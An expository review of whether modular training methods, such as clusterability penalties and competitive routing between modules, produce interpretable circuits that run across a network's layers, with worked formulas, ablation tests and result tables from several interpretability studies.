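# Whether modular training can yield circuits that run across a network's layers

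## Modules, circuits and what a chain of modules would be

Modular training is a family of methods that push a neural network towards dividing its units into groups, called modules, that work separately. Some researchers want modules for efficiency, since a computer can skip the parts of a network not needed for a given input. Others want them for interpretability, the study of how a network gets from its input to its output. They hope that modules in successive layers will join into circuits, so that a researcher could follow one computation through the whole network.

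A neural network calculates its output in layers, each made of many units, or neurons. For a given input, each unit produces one number, called its activation. The unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which often just replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. In an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixels and the output is a score for each class, such as "dog" or "truck". Nobody decides what the units in between should respond to, and many respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

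### Modules by weights and modules by use

A module is a group of units that researchers treat as one part of the network, usually within a single layer. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, start by dividing a layer into equal blocks of neighbouring units, which have no distinct roles before training. Grouping units this way is easy, but a block only becomes a module in an interesting sense through its weights or its use.

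A structural module has strong connections inside the group and weak ones to other groups. If units 1 to 100 of one layer feed units 1 to 100 of the next and hardly anything else, those units form a structural module. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure how far a layer's weights have this form with a quantity they call clusterability:

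$$C = \frac{\text{sum of } W_{ij}^2 \text{ over pairs } (i,j) \text{ in the same module}}{\text{sum of } W_{ij}^2 \text{ over all pairs } (i,j)}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight between unit $i$ in one layer and unit $j$ in the next. With four equal modules and random weights, about a quarter of the squared weight falls inside the modules, so $C$ is about 0.25. If no connections cross between modules, $C$ is 1.

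A usage-based module is one that a particular kind of input activates, whatever its weights look like. An example is a block of units that responds strongly to pictures of dogs and weakly to everything else. A routed layer has a routing rule, which determines which of the layer's modules stay active for each input. Under top-1 routing, only one module per layer stays active. In Rossigneux and Haroun's networks, whose modules compete for inputs during training, the module with the largest overall activation stays active and the activations of the others go to zero. A class's dominant module is the one that stays active most often for pictures of that class.

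Class-module mutual information measures how much the winning module tells an observer about the class of the input:

$$I = \sum_{c,k} p(c,k)\,\ln\frac{p(c,k)}{p(c)\,p(k)}$$

The term $p(c,k)$ is the probability that an input belongs to class $c$ and goes to module $k$. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For example, there might be 100 equally common classes and four modules. If each class always goes to one module, and each module receives 25 classes, then knowing the module cuts the possible classes from 100 to 25, and the mutual information is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the choice of module is unrelated to the class, the mutual information is zero.

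A network's weights can be divided into modules without the modules specializing strongly in different tasks. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained small networks with two modules of 25 units each. Each module received a picture of its own digit and had to recognize it, but the right answer also depended on whether the two digits had the same parity. In principle, the modules needed to share only a single bit. They specialized only weakly, even when the networks had fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between modules. Strong specialization appeared only when the networks had almost none of those connections.

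Both definitions also assume that a module consists of whole units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that different functions often occupy separate directions in a network's activations even where no single unit has a single function. A search for modules among whole units would miss this separation. For example, if one unit carries the sum of two quantities and its neighbour carries their difference, neither unit is specialized, but adding the two activations gives twice the first quantity and subtracting them gives twice the second.

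### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a connected set of units or modules, usually across several layers, that carries out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers and defined a circuit as a set of features (things that a unit or a combination of units detects) together with the weights between them. One of their examples is a unit that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. The weights from the wheel and window detectors show how the unit detects a car, whereas its activations show only when it does. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the general reason for studying circuits, which is that many behaviours come from components that interact across layers, and describing each component in isolation leaves out the interaction.

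Researchers use ablation to test whether a supposed circuit is responsible for a behavior. They switch off part of the network and observe what changes. Some set the activations to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead freezes them at their average value, which often disrupts the network less because zero may be a value that later layers rarely received in training.

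One circuit that Gao and colleagues found closes a string in program code with the matching quotation mark. Early units detect the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network carries that information to the point where the string ends. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across their tasks, the models still performed well when the researchers switched off everything outside the relevant circuit, but did badly when they switched off only that circuit.

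### The promise

Gao and colleagues obtained that circuit by pruning a specially trained network down to the few parts that the task needed. Modular training might yield circuits made of larger pieces, with the boundaries already in place. Rossigneux and Haroun write in their limitations section that the main promise of modular training for interpretability is to obtain whole circuits, "connected chains of modules that support particular computations across depth". They divide a single layer in most of their experiments and never more than three. They judge this to fall short of "complete circuit recovery", but a preliminary experiment with two routed layers makes them hopeful.

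A module chain is a sequence of modules in successive layers in which each module uses what the previous one computed. This causal dependence of a later module on a particular earlier one is called a link. Golechha and colleagues point out that for structural modules to form a chain, the units that form a module at the output of one weight matrix would have to be the same units that form a module at the input of the next.

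A chain of modules would make a network much easier to analyse. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how language models produce individual words, using an auxiliary model that re-expresses the network's activity as more readable features. Even after pruning, the graph of the features behind one output often had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. To read it, they grouped related features by hand into "supernodes", because no automatic method they tried covered all the groupings they needed. A network already divided into modules would save some of that work. In Rossigneux and Haroun's classifier, two successive layers of 512 units have 262,144 weights between them. With four modules in each layer, an analyst would have only 16 possible links between modules to examine, and could follow a picture of a dog through the network by noting which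 module handles it at each layer.

The saving is limited because, with equal blocks, each of those 16 links would still bundle some 16,000 weights. A map of the links would show where a computation goes but not how each step works. Ameisen and colleagues also chose their groups afresh for each prompt, whereas modules fixed by training cannot be regrouped. In one case they grouped three features for the word "digital" because only its initial D mattered to the acronym the model was completing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing what the parts do and validating the descriptions. It includes training for modularity among the ways to make decomposition easier, but the parts would still have to be described and the descriptions validated.

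### Four tests of a module chain

A small image classifier that sorts pictures into cats, dogs, cars and trucks might have two layers with two modules each. In the first layer, module A1 responds to fur, ears and snouts, and module B1 to wheels and windows. In the second, A2 responds to whole animals and B2 to whole vehicles. A1 and A2 would have to pass four tests before we could safely conclude that they form a chain for recognising animals.

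| Test | What has to hold | In the imagined classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Specialization | Each module has a distinct role | A1 detects parts of animals and A2 whole animals; neither does the same for vehicles |
| Link | The later module depends on that particular earlier module | On animal pictures, switching off A1 changes A2's activity far more than switching off B1 does |
| Sufficiency | The chain alone performs the task | With B1 and B2 off, the classifier still tells cats from dogs |
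| Necessity | Removing the chain harms that task more than others | With A1 and A2 off, the classifier fails on cats and dogs but still tells cars from trucks |

The tests adapt the sufficiency and necessity checks of circuit research. They also cover specialization and link, because calling a set of modules a chain implies something about what each module does and where it gets its information. High mutual information would show that A1 wins on animal pictures, for example, but not that anything later in the network uses A1.

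Testing for a link requires a selective intervention, because A1 and A2 could both be active for animals even if A2 gets most of its information elsewhere, perhaps from weak activity in B1 or over a connection that bypasses the first layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes path patching, in which researchers alter only what one component passes to another. When the imagined classifier is shown a dog, they could replace A1's contribution to A2 with the one it makes for a truck, and see whether A2 still responds as if to a dog.

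Ameisen and colleagues similarly tested dependences between groups of features. While a language model was adding 36 and 59, they suppressed the features for the last digit of one of the numbers. This weakened later features for the last digit of the sum but left features for its approximate size mostly intact. The second result matters as much as the first, because an intervention that disturbed everything downstream would be weak evidence for any particular link.

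Golechha and colleagues test whether a single module is sufficient and necessary for a task. They switch off every other module in the layer to see what that module can do alone, then switch off only that module and keep the others. In a classifier for ten kinds of image, one module was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Testing a chain means doing the same in several layers at once.

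Removing any large block of a layer is likely to do some damage, so the results need a baseline. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares each circuit with randomly chosen ones. A circuit passes the paper's sufficiency test if it reproduces the model's behaviour more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do. It passes the test of "partial necessity" if, at least 90% of the time, removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit.

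Rossigneux and Haroun instead compare tasks. They switch off a module and compare the loss of accuracy on the classes for which it is dominant with the loss on all other classes. The necessity test for a chain also compares tasks, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a reason for doing so. In that paper, circuits made of large components recurred reliably across examples of a task, but circuits for unrelated tasks were very similar. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks but were inconsistent from one example to the next. Modules are typically larger than a neuron and smaller than a layer, so they might avoid both problems or have either one.

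Ablation can also mislead. Shi and colleagues found that removing either of two circuits in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, appeared to do more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when they replaced the removed activations with ones from slightly altered inputs, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Evidence that a circuit is necessary therefore needs to be paired with evidence that it is sufficient, and preferably with results from more than one kind of ablation.

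Circuits found in trained models rarely pass every test, so mixed results would not make a module chain unusual. Shi and colleagues applied three stricter tests: the circuit must perform as well as the full model, the rest of the model must retain nothing relevant to the task, and the circuit must contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had deliberately built into a model passed all three. Of four circuits found in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed a single test and two passed none, although all four reproduced their models' behaviour better than chance would explain.

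A chain with one module per layer is also the simplest shape a circuit can have. Real circuits often branch and merge. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers of an image classifier. It has two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, which inhibit each other and then merge in units that respond to both. Some features also reach the later units by shorter routes. In the addition example of Ameisen and colleagues, one path computes the last digit, two others estimate the size of the sum, and their results combine to give the answer.

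In a circuit like this, the link test applies to each connection separately, and the sufficiency and necessity tests apply to all branches together. A researcher who switched off only the left-facing pathway and tested the network on right-facing dogs could wrongly conclude that the pathway plays no part in recognising dogs.

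## Experiments that separate modules by their weights

Researchers looked for structural modules in ordinary networks before they tried to produce them by training. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a whole network as a graph whose nodes are the network's units. Two units in neighbouring layers share an edge, whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The researchers divided this graph into 12 clusters using spectral clustering, which favours strong edges inside clusters and weak edges between them. A cluster could span several layers, and it needed units from at least two to have any internal edges, because units in the same layer do not connect to each other.

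Filan and colleagues scored each division with the normalized cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of clusters, $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum, over the cluster's units, of the strengths of all edges attached to each unit. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives roughly the share of a cluster's connection strength that goes to other clusters. The table shows results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Pruning deletes the weakest weights, here until 90% are gone, and dropout switches off random units during training.

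| Network | n-cut | Share of connection strength leaving a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 to 10.4 | 85–87% |
| Trained | 10.02 | 84% |
| Trained and pruned | 8.88 | 74% |
| Trained with dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 70% |

Filan and colleagues tested whether these clusters arose merely from having a few large weights by shuffling the weights within each layer and clustering the result. Every trained network in the table had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Learning seems to be responsible, because networks that failed to learn a set of random images with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, while networks that memorized a smaller random set were more clusterable than theirs.

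The networks do have modular structure, but only a little. Even in the best case in the table, 70% of the connection strength crosses a boundary between modules. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper replaced, described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, gave mixed results. After pruning, small ones were less clusterable than their shuffled versions. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were only about 1% to 7% lower.

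Filan and colleagues also tried to create clusters on purpose. In one method, they gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags before training, then multiplied the weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and those between units with different tags by 0.6. They used the same ten tags in every hidden layer, so the network began with ten loosely separated strands running from its first hidden layer to its last. After training and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75, so a little under half of the connection strength left its cluster, and accuracy did not fall. This is a large change for a method that only rescales the initial weights, although the effect was much smaller in convolutional networks. The strands resemble module chains in their wiring, but Filan and colleagues examined only the weights, so their results don't show what any strand computed.

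In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) investigated the function of such clusters. They split each network-wide cluster into one piece per layer, reasoning that layers at different depths represent different things. Then they compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Removing a piece reduced accuracy more than removing random groups did, more often than expected by chance. A single artificial image could excite many of a piece's units, which suggests that the units respond to related features of the input. But the pieces were not specific to classes. In most of the networks, removing a piece affected the classes more evenly than removing random units did.

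Hod and colleagues repeated the analysis with clusters found separately for each layer, using only its connections to the adjacent layers. They had expected these clusters to be worse than network-wide ones, because the algorithm did not use the rest of the network, but found no clear difference. Clustering the whole network at once therefore did not clearly make the piece of a cluster within each layer more important or coherent. This comparison does not test whether the pieces of one cluster work together across layers, and they say that their approach does not identify relationships between groups.

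### Training a layer to separate

Golechha and colleagues turned from finding modules to training them in. They also changed the scale, from the whole network to one weight matrix at a time. Their clusterability measure, $C$, is the share of a matrix's squared weight that lies inside modules. For example, a matrix might connect four input units to four output units, with two modules:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1&1\\2&2&1&1\\1&1&2&2\\1&1&2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\frac{8\times 2^2}{8\times 2^2+8\times 1^2}=\frac{32}{40}=0.8$$

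The eight weights inside the two blocks contribute 32 to the sum of squared weights and the eight between them contribute 8, so 80% of the total is inside the modules. With absolute weights, which Filan and colleagues use in their graphs, the share would be only two thirds. Squaring makes large weights count for more, so a network can have high clusterability and still have many weak connections between modules.

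Ordinary training produces little separation by this measure. Golechha and colleagues adapted spectral clustering to group the inputs and outputs of a single matrix, and applied it to a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. With two modules, clusterability was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, clusterability with four modules was 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance.

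To increase it, they added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda \sum_{u} C_u$$

The first part measures errors on the task, and the sum runs over the weight matrices that are supposed to become modular. Because $C$ is a ratio, shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not raise it. It rises only when the weights between modules shrink relative to those inside them. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much clusterability counts relative to the task loss. Golechha and colleagues reported results for $\lambda = 40$ and found them stable across other values, though their table of settings lists 20. At 40, raising the clusterability of one matrix by 0.01 reduces the total loss as much as lowering the task loss by 0.4. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has a task loss of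 about 2.3, so the pressure to separate the modules is strong.

The researchers choose the modules before training and never change them. Most experiments use four equal blocks of neighbouring units. One division is about as good as another at this stage, because no unit in an untrained network has a role yet. Golechha and colleagues also tried starting from clusters based on which weights changed together during training. These gave slightly higher clusterability at first, but the advantage disappeared once the new loss term took effect.

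The method separates the weights. Two passes through the fine-tuning data raised Pythia-70m's clusterability with four modules from 0.24 to 0.97. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly with every component completely clusterable, and it appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary network. In GPT-2 small, the input matrices of the feed-forward layers could generally become more modular than the output matrices before performance suffered.

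Modules can still influence each other even at a clusterability of 0.97. With four equal modules, each output unit has three times as many inputs from other modules as from its own. If the input activations are similar in size and unrelated, the combined signal from the other modules will typically be about a fifth as strong as that from its own module. That could be enough to pass on simple information, such as whether a number is odd or even.

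### What the separated modules do

Golechha and colleagues published *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* in February 2025. One of its main conclusions was that modular training makes modules specialize. By July they had retitled the paper *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* and reversed that conclusion, reporting that clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits".

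The evidence on specialization comes from their ON and OFF interventions. ON tests whether a module is sufficient by keeping only that module of a layer on, and OFF tests whether it is necessary by turning only that module off. On CIFAR-10, the results looked promising at first. The module that was sufficient and necessary for trucks had a counterpart for deer, and a third module could recognise ships almost on its own and also helped with airplanes and birds.

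However, the February version showed these class-by-class results only for the clustered network. Any fixed block of units is likely to matter more for some classes than for others, even in a network with no pressure towards modularity, so a module that recognises trucks does not by itself show that the training worked. The results need to be compared with those from equal-sized blocks in an ordinary network, and by July Golechha and colleagues had concluded that clustered networks do not specialise more than ordinary ones. Rossigneux and Haroun, who later used the method as a baseline on a larger image task, also write that it fails to produce semantic specialisation and reduces accuracy.

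For GPT-2, the February version did include an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia text. Golechha and colleagues took the examples that the full model predicted correctly, kept one of the four modules on at a time, and counted how many modules failed. They reported that the modular model needed only one or two modules for most examples, while the ordinary model often needed three or four. They added in an appendix that, for many examples, three of the four modules could each give the right answer alone.

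The July version instead reports that for about 80% of data points, no single module of the modular GPT-2 model could produce the right answer, though one of its appendices still has the earlier reading. Both accounts are consistent with two modules together often being enough, but they contradict each other on whether a single module usually is. The later account fits the paper's revised conclusion and suggests that modules with almost no connections between them still depended on one another's contributions.

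The 80% figure is also limited evidence. The test set three quarters of the modular part of a single layer, layer 5, to zero. Later layers had received input from all four modules throughout training, so they might fail on such an unusual input even if the remaining module had done its job. A failed ON intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Golechha and colleagues also ran interventions on Pythia and on Gemma, a family of language models from Google, and concluded overall that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

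### Smaller circuits

The finding kept in the revision is about effective circuit size. For each class, Golechha and colleagues used an automatic procedure to repeatedly remove connections that do not contribute to recognising it. The effective circuit is what remains, and its size is the fraction of the network's parameters it contains. On CIFAR-10, effective circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61.25% more parameters than those in the clustered network, which means modular training made them about 38% smaller.

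Training pushes some weights towards zero, and the pruning procedure can then remove them, but there are too few of these weights to account for the difference. Golechha and colleagues say the penalty affects 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters. The right figure is probably 3,072, since a layer that connects 64 units to 64 others in four blocks has 1,024 weights inside the blocks and 3,072 between them. Either way, that is about 1% of the network or less.

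Most of the saving must therefore come from other layers, and the network's dimensions suggest how. Each of the 64 units that feed the modular layer has 4,096 incoming weights, which is more than the total number of weights that the penalty pushes down. If separating the modules means that a class no longer needs one of these units, the pruning procedure can drop all 4,096, so a change to one matrix can shrink a circuit that spans several layers.

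Effective circuit size is the only one of Golechha and colleagues' measures that spans layers. A smaller circuit leaves researchers less to search, but it need not consist of modules. The procedure removes individual connections, so the weights left for "truck" could be scattered thinly through all four modules or form a path through one. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to locate the remaining weights and then check whether classes with similar features share the same route.

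The February version also gives a mathematical reason why modular layers should be easier to analyse. Networks can represent more features than they have units by assigning features to nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of units. If every feature stays within a block, four blocks of 16 units have room for far fewer features than one block of 64. That is a strong condition, because the units of all four blocks still form one layer, and if the next weight matrix is not modular, it can read combinations that span several blocks. How much simpler the representation becomes therefore depends partly on how later layers use it.

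### Why separation does not bring specialization

Béna and Goodman provide the clearest evidence that the disappointing result on specialization was not peculiar to one training method. Instead of encouraging separation with a penalty, they fixed the fraction $p$ of possible connections between their two densely connected modules. A common measure of structural modularity, $Q$, then depends on $p$ alone:

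$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The modularity measure is 0 when every possible connection between the modules exists and 0.5 when none do. With one in ten of these connections, it is 0.41, which already looks very modular. If all the weights were equal, such a network's clusterability would be 0.91. Yet modules in this range still specialized only weakly.

The task should have made specialization easy, since each module had its own digit to recognize and needed to share only one bit. Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways: whether a separate classifier could identify a digit from one module's activity, how much removing a module hurt the recognition of each digit, and how closely a module's activity followed each digit. All three measures showed the same pattern, so the result does not depend on any one of them.

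Modules specialized mostly because resources were scarce. When each module had its own input, the important limit was the number of connections between them. When both modules saw both digits, the important limit was module size, because they divided the work only when a module was too small to recognize both digits itself. Modules also specialized less when the two digits tended to be the same, because knowing one then helped identify the other.

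These findings may explain the CIFAR-10 result. Golechha and colleagues' image classifier has an ordinary dense layer before the modular one, so every module can receive information about any part of the image, much as when both modules receive both digits. If each module has enough capacity to help with all ten classes, the penalty does not push it to concentrate on a few. The comparison is loose, because Béna and Goodman studied toy networks with only two modules, and they caution that $Q$ may not be the best measure of structural modularity. But their experiment shows that separate wiring does not always produce separate functions.

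### From one matrix to several layers

Separating several matrices in this way would not be enough to form a chain, because the modules of consecutive matrices also have to match. Suppose module A of the first matrix feeds units 1 to 16 of the middle layer, while units 9 to 24 belong to one module of the second matrix. Both matrices could have a clusterability of 1, but half of A's output would go into one module of the next layer and half into another, so a researcher could not follow A as a single module through both matrices.

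Golechha and colleagues propose matching the clusters across layers but do not test it. This would be easy to do with fixed blocks, by dividing the middle layer the same way for both matrices. If clusterability then reached 1 throughout, the network would consist of several strands that could not exchange information until the end. That would show where each strand gets its input, but not whether it performs an identifiable computation. Single-layer interventions cannot show that either. They can establish that a module is sufficient for recognizing trucks at that depth, but not which earlier module supplied the information it used.

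Béna and Goodman's networks hint at what might happen in matched strands that can communicate. The networks are recurrent, meaning they apply the same weights at each of several time steps. If we treat each step as a layer, each module feeds mainly into itself in the next layer, so the modules match by construction. With separate inputs, the modules began by specializing in their own digits. But when they could exchange a lot of information, their specialization dropped as soon as the exchange began, and with noisy inputs it kept falling. A module with a clear role in one layer may therefore lose it in the next, even if the wiring keeps its boundaries intact.

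*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which predates all of this work, describes the most direct attempt to establish links between structural modules. The experiment used one network trained to classify pictures of clothing. Its clusters spanned several layers, and the researchers treated the part of a cluster in each layer as a separate piece. They took two important pieces, X and Y, with Y in a later layer, and switched off each alone and then both together. If removing X did no further harm once Y was gone, they conjectured that everything X computed had passed through Y. If removing Y did no further harm once X was gone, they conjectured that Y got all its information from X.

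From such pairs they drew a graph of which pieces depended on which. Pieces of the same cluster in different layers seemed to send information to each other, as one would hope. But they inferred this only from the network's final accuracy. If removing X already ruins the network's ability to recognise shirts, removing Y may add little damage even if Y never received anything from X. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers would have needed to switch off X and check whether Y's activity changed.

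## Experiments that make modules compete for inputs

Golechha and colleagues separated modules by their weights, and the modules did not specialize. Rossigneux and Haroun's method, Sparse Competitive Modules, instead makes the modules in a layer compete for each input, and only the winner stays active. Béna and Goodman's results give some reason to expect this method to produce specialization. Modules in their networks specialized mostly when resources were scarce, and a layer that can use only one of its four modules for each picture has few resources.

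### How a module wins an input

The main network is a small image classifier. Three convolutional stages turn a picture into 2,048 numbers, which pass through three hidden layers of 512 units each (fc1, fc2 and fc3) and then a final layer that scores 100 classes. Most of the experiments divide only fc2. For each picture, the divided layer works as follows:

1. The units form $K$ blocks. With $K=4$, each block has 128 units.
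2. Each block has an energy $E_k$, the square root of the sum of its squared activations. It is large when the block's units respond strongly.
3. A function called the softmax converts the energies into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. The block with the highest energy keeps its activations, and those of all the other blocks go to zero.

The softmax is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{E_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{E_j/\tau}}$$

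where $\tau$ is the temperature. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between blocks. Suppose a picture produces energies of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the temperature is 1. Then $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^1$ about 2.7, which makes a total of 28.2. The first block gets a probability of about 0.71 and the others about 0.10 each. The first block wins, and fc3 receives only that block's activations.

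The energies alone decide the winner, but training needs the probabilities. A small change in energy usually leaves the winner the same, so the choice itself gives training nothing to adjust, whereas the probabilities shift smoothly. Training uses them in two entropy terms, which it adds to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q(x_i)) - H(\bar q)\right], \qquad H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

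Here $B$ is the number of pictures in a batch, $q(x_i)$ holds the module probabilities for picture $i$, and $\bar q$ is their average over the batch. Entropy is zero when one module has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all modules have equal shares, so the first term is small when one module has most of the probability for each picture. The second term rewards even use of the modules across the batch. The table shows the routing loss, which is the part in square brackets, for four pictures and four modules.

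| Batch | Average entropy per picture | Entropy of average use | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energies of 3, 1, 1 and 1, with a different favourite for each picture | 0.92 | 1.39 | −0.47 |
| The same energies, with module 1 the favourite for every picture | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Equal energies for every picture | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Complete certainty, with a different module for each picture | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

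Favouring one module for every input is thus no better than having no preference. The routing loss is also small. Rossigneux and Haroun set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so with four modules the routing loss can change the total by at most 0.14, while a classifier that guesses among 100 classes has a task loss of about 4.6. Modules specialise mainly because the losing ones are switched off. The classification error for a picture then adjusts only the winning module at each layer, which gets better at the kinds of pictures it already wins.

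The routing loss does not use class labels, so the modules could divide the pictures by brightness or background. Rossigneux and Haroun rely on the task loss to favour divisions that help with classification. Confident choices are also not evidence of specialization. If every activation doubles, the energies in the example become 6, 2, 2 and 2, and the winning module's probability rises from 0.71 to 0.95, although the modules are no more different than before.

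Both ingredients have precedents in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks called experts. A separate component, the router, usually selects a few experts for each input. In *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, Ly, Xie and colleagues (2025) removed the routers from two trained language models and selected the experts with the largest internal activations. Without retraining, one model kept up to 95% of its performance and the other up to 71%, so the size of an expert's activations carries information about whether the expert suits an input. In *Dense Training, Sparse Inference*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2024) used the same pair of entropy terms with a learned router.

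### Collapse onto one module

Without the balance term, competition can easily end with a single winner. A module that by chance responds slightly more strongly wins more pictures, so it gets more training and responds even more strongly. If it wins every picture in a layer with four modules, the other three go unused.

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces this feedback to one equation. Two experts have scores, and a softmax with temperature $T$ turns the scores into probabilities of selection. Selection raises an expert's score with strength $a$, and all scores decay at rate $\gamma$. The difference $y$ between the two scores then changes as

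$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a\tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y$$

If $a$ is at most $2\gamma T$, the decay returns the experts to equal use. Above that threshold, equal use is unstable and any small difference grows. For example, when $\gamma$ and $T$ both equal 1, the threshold is 2, and at $a=3$ one expert ends up with about 93% of the inputs.

Kiselev also trained a small model that used only one expert at a time and had a built-in bias towards one of its two experts. A weak balance penalty made almost no difference. Above a certain strength, the penalty evened out the load considerably and also reduced the model's error. Sparse Competitive Modules uses a different selection rule but has the same kind of feedback, so its balance term presumably also has to reach a certain strength before it works.

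It also has to act early. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows that an expert whose probability is close to zero responds only weakly to training, even when using it more would reduce the loss. In the paper's simplest case, with two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, recovery time is inversely proportional to the neglected expert's starting probability, so an expert that starts at 0.1% takes about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 1%. In Sparse Competitive Modules, a module that never wins also gets no correction from the classification error.

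The balance term worked well. Rossigneux and Haroun measure balance by the effective number of modules, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of how often each module wins. With four modules, this number was 3.97, almost the maximum of 4.

Using all modules equally does not conflict with specialization as long as each batch is varied, and a batch here has 128 pictures from 100 classes. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) encountered this conflict in *EMO*, where they wanted a language model to use the same experts throughout a document. When they balanced use over only a few documents at a time, the penalty for uneven use spread each document across many experts and made training unstable. They solved this by balancing over a much larger set of documents.

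### Modules of different sizes

Equal blocks give every module the same number of units, whether or not it needs them. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore developed a version in which modules also compete for units. They place the units of a layer around a circle, with the centres of the modules at equal distances. Unit $j$ belongs to module $k$ to the degree

$$G_{jk} = \frac{\exp\left(-d_{jk}^2/2\tau_g\sigma_k^2\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(-d_{jm}^2/2\tau_g\sigma_m^2\right)}$$

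where $d_{jk}$ is the distance around the circle from the unit to the module's centre, $\sigma_k$ is the module's width and $\tau_g$ is another temperature. Training adjusts the widths, but their total is fixed, so one module can grow only if others shrink. On a straight line, the modules at the two ends would have only one neighbour to compete with, and the circle removes this disadvantage.

This "Gaussian ring" raised class-module mutual information from 0.409 to 0.638 nats with four modules, from 0.730 to 0.891 with eight, and from 1.150 to 1.297 with sixteen. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage points. Rossigneux and Haroun use the ring in their other experiments unless they state otherwise.

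The ring does make the modules less distinct. Each unit's activation counts towards a module in proportion to its membership, and a unit halfway between two centres belongs about equally to both. When one of those modules wins and the other is switched off, the unit stays partly active. Equal blocks have clean boundaries, which makes it easier to trace a computation from one module to another.

### Accuracy and specialization in a single layer

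The main comparison divides fc2 into four modules. The clustered network uses the clusterability loss of Golechha and colleagues. Both this network and the ordinary one keep all their units active, and their "winning" module is the block with the highest energy. The ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Class-module mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
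| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 58.77 ± 0.38% | 0.036 ± 0.006 |
| ImageNet-100 | Clustered | 57.67 ± 0.26% | 0.049 ± 0.012 |
| ImageNet-100 | Competitive | 57.84 ± 0.59% | 0.649 ± 0.128 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 47.76 ± 2.10% | 0.114 ± 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clustered | 49.00 ± 1.10% | 0.139 ± 0.037 |
| CIFAR-100 | Competitive | 48.94 ± 2.40% | 0.493 ± 0.194 |

On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 classes from ImageNet, competition lowered accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points and increased mutual information 18-fold. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, mutual information increased about fourfold, and the differences in accuracy are too small to mean much given the variation between runs. Two random selections of 100 ImageNet classes gave similar results, with mutual information of 0.51 and 0.58 and no real loss of accuracy.

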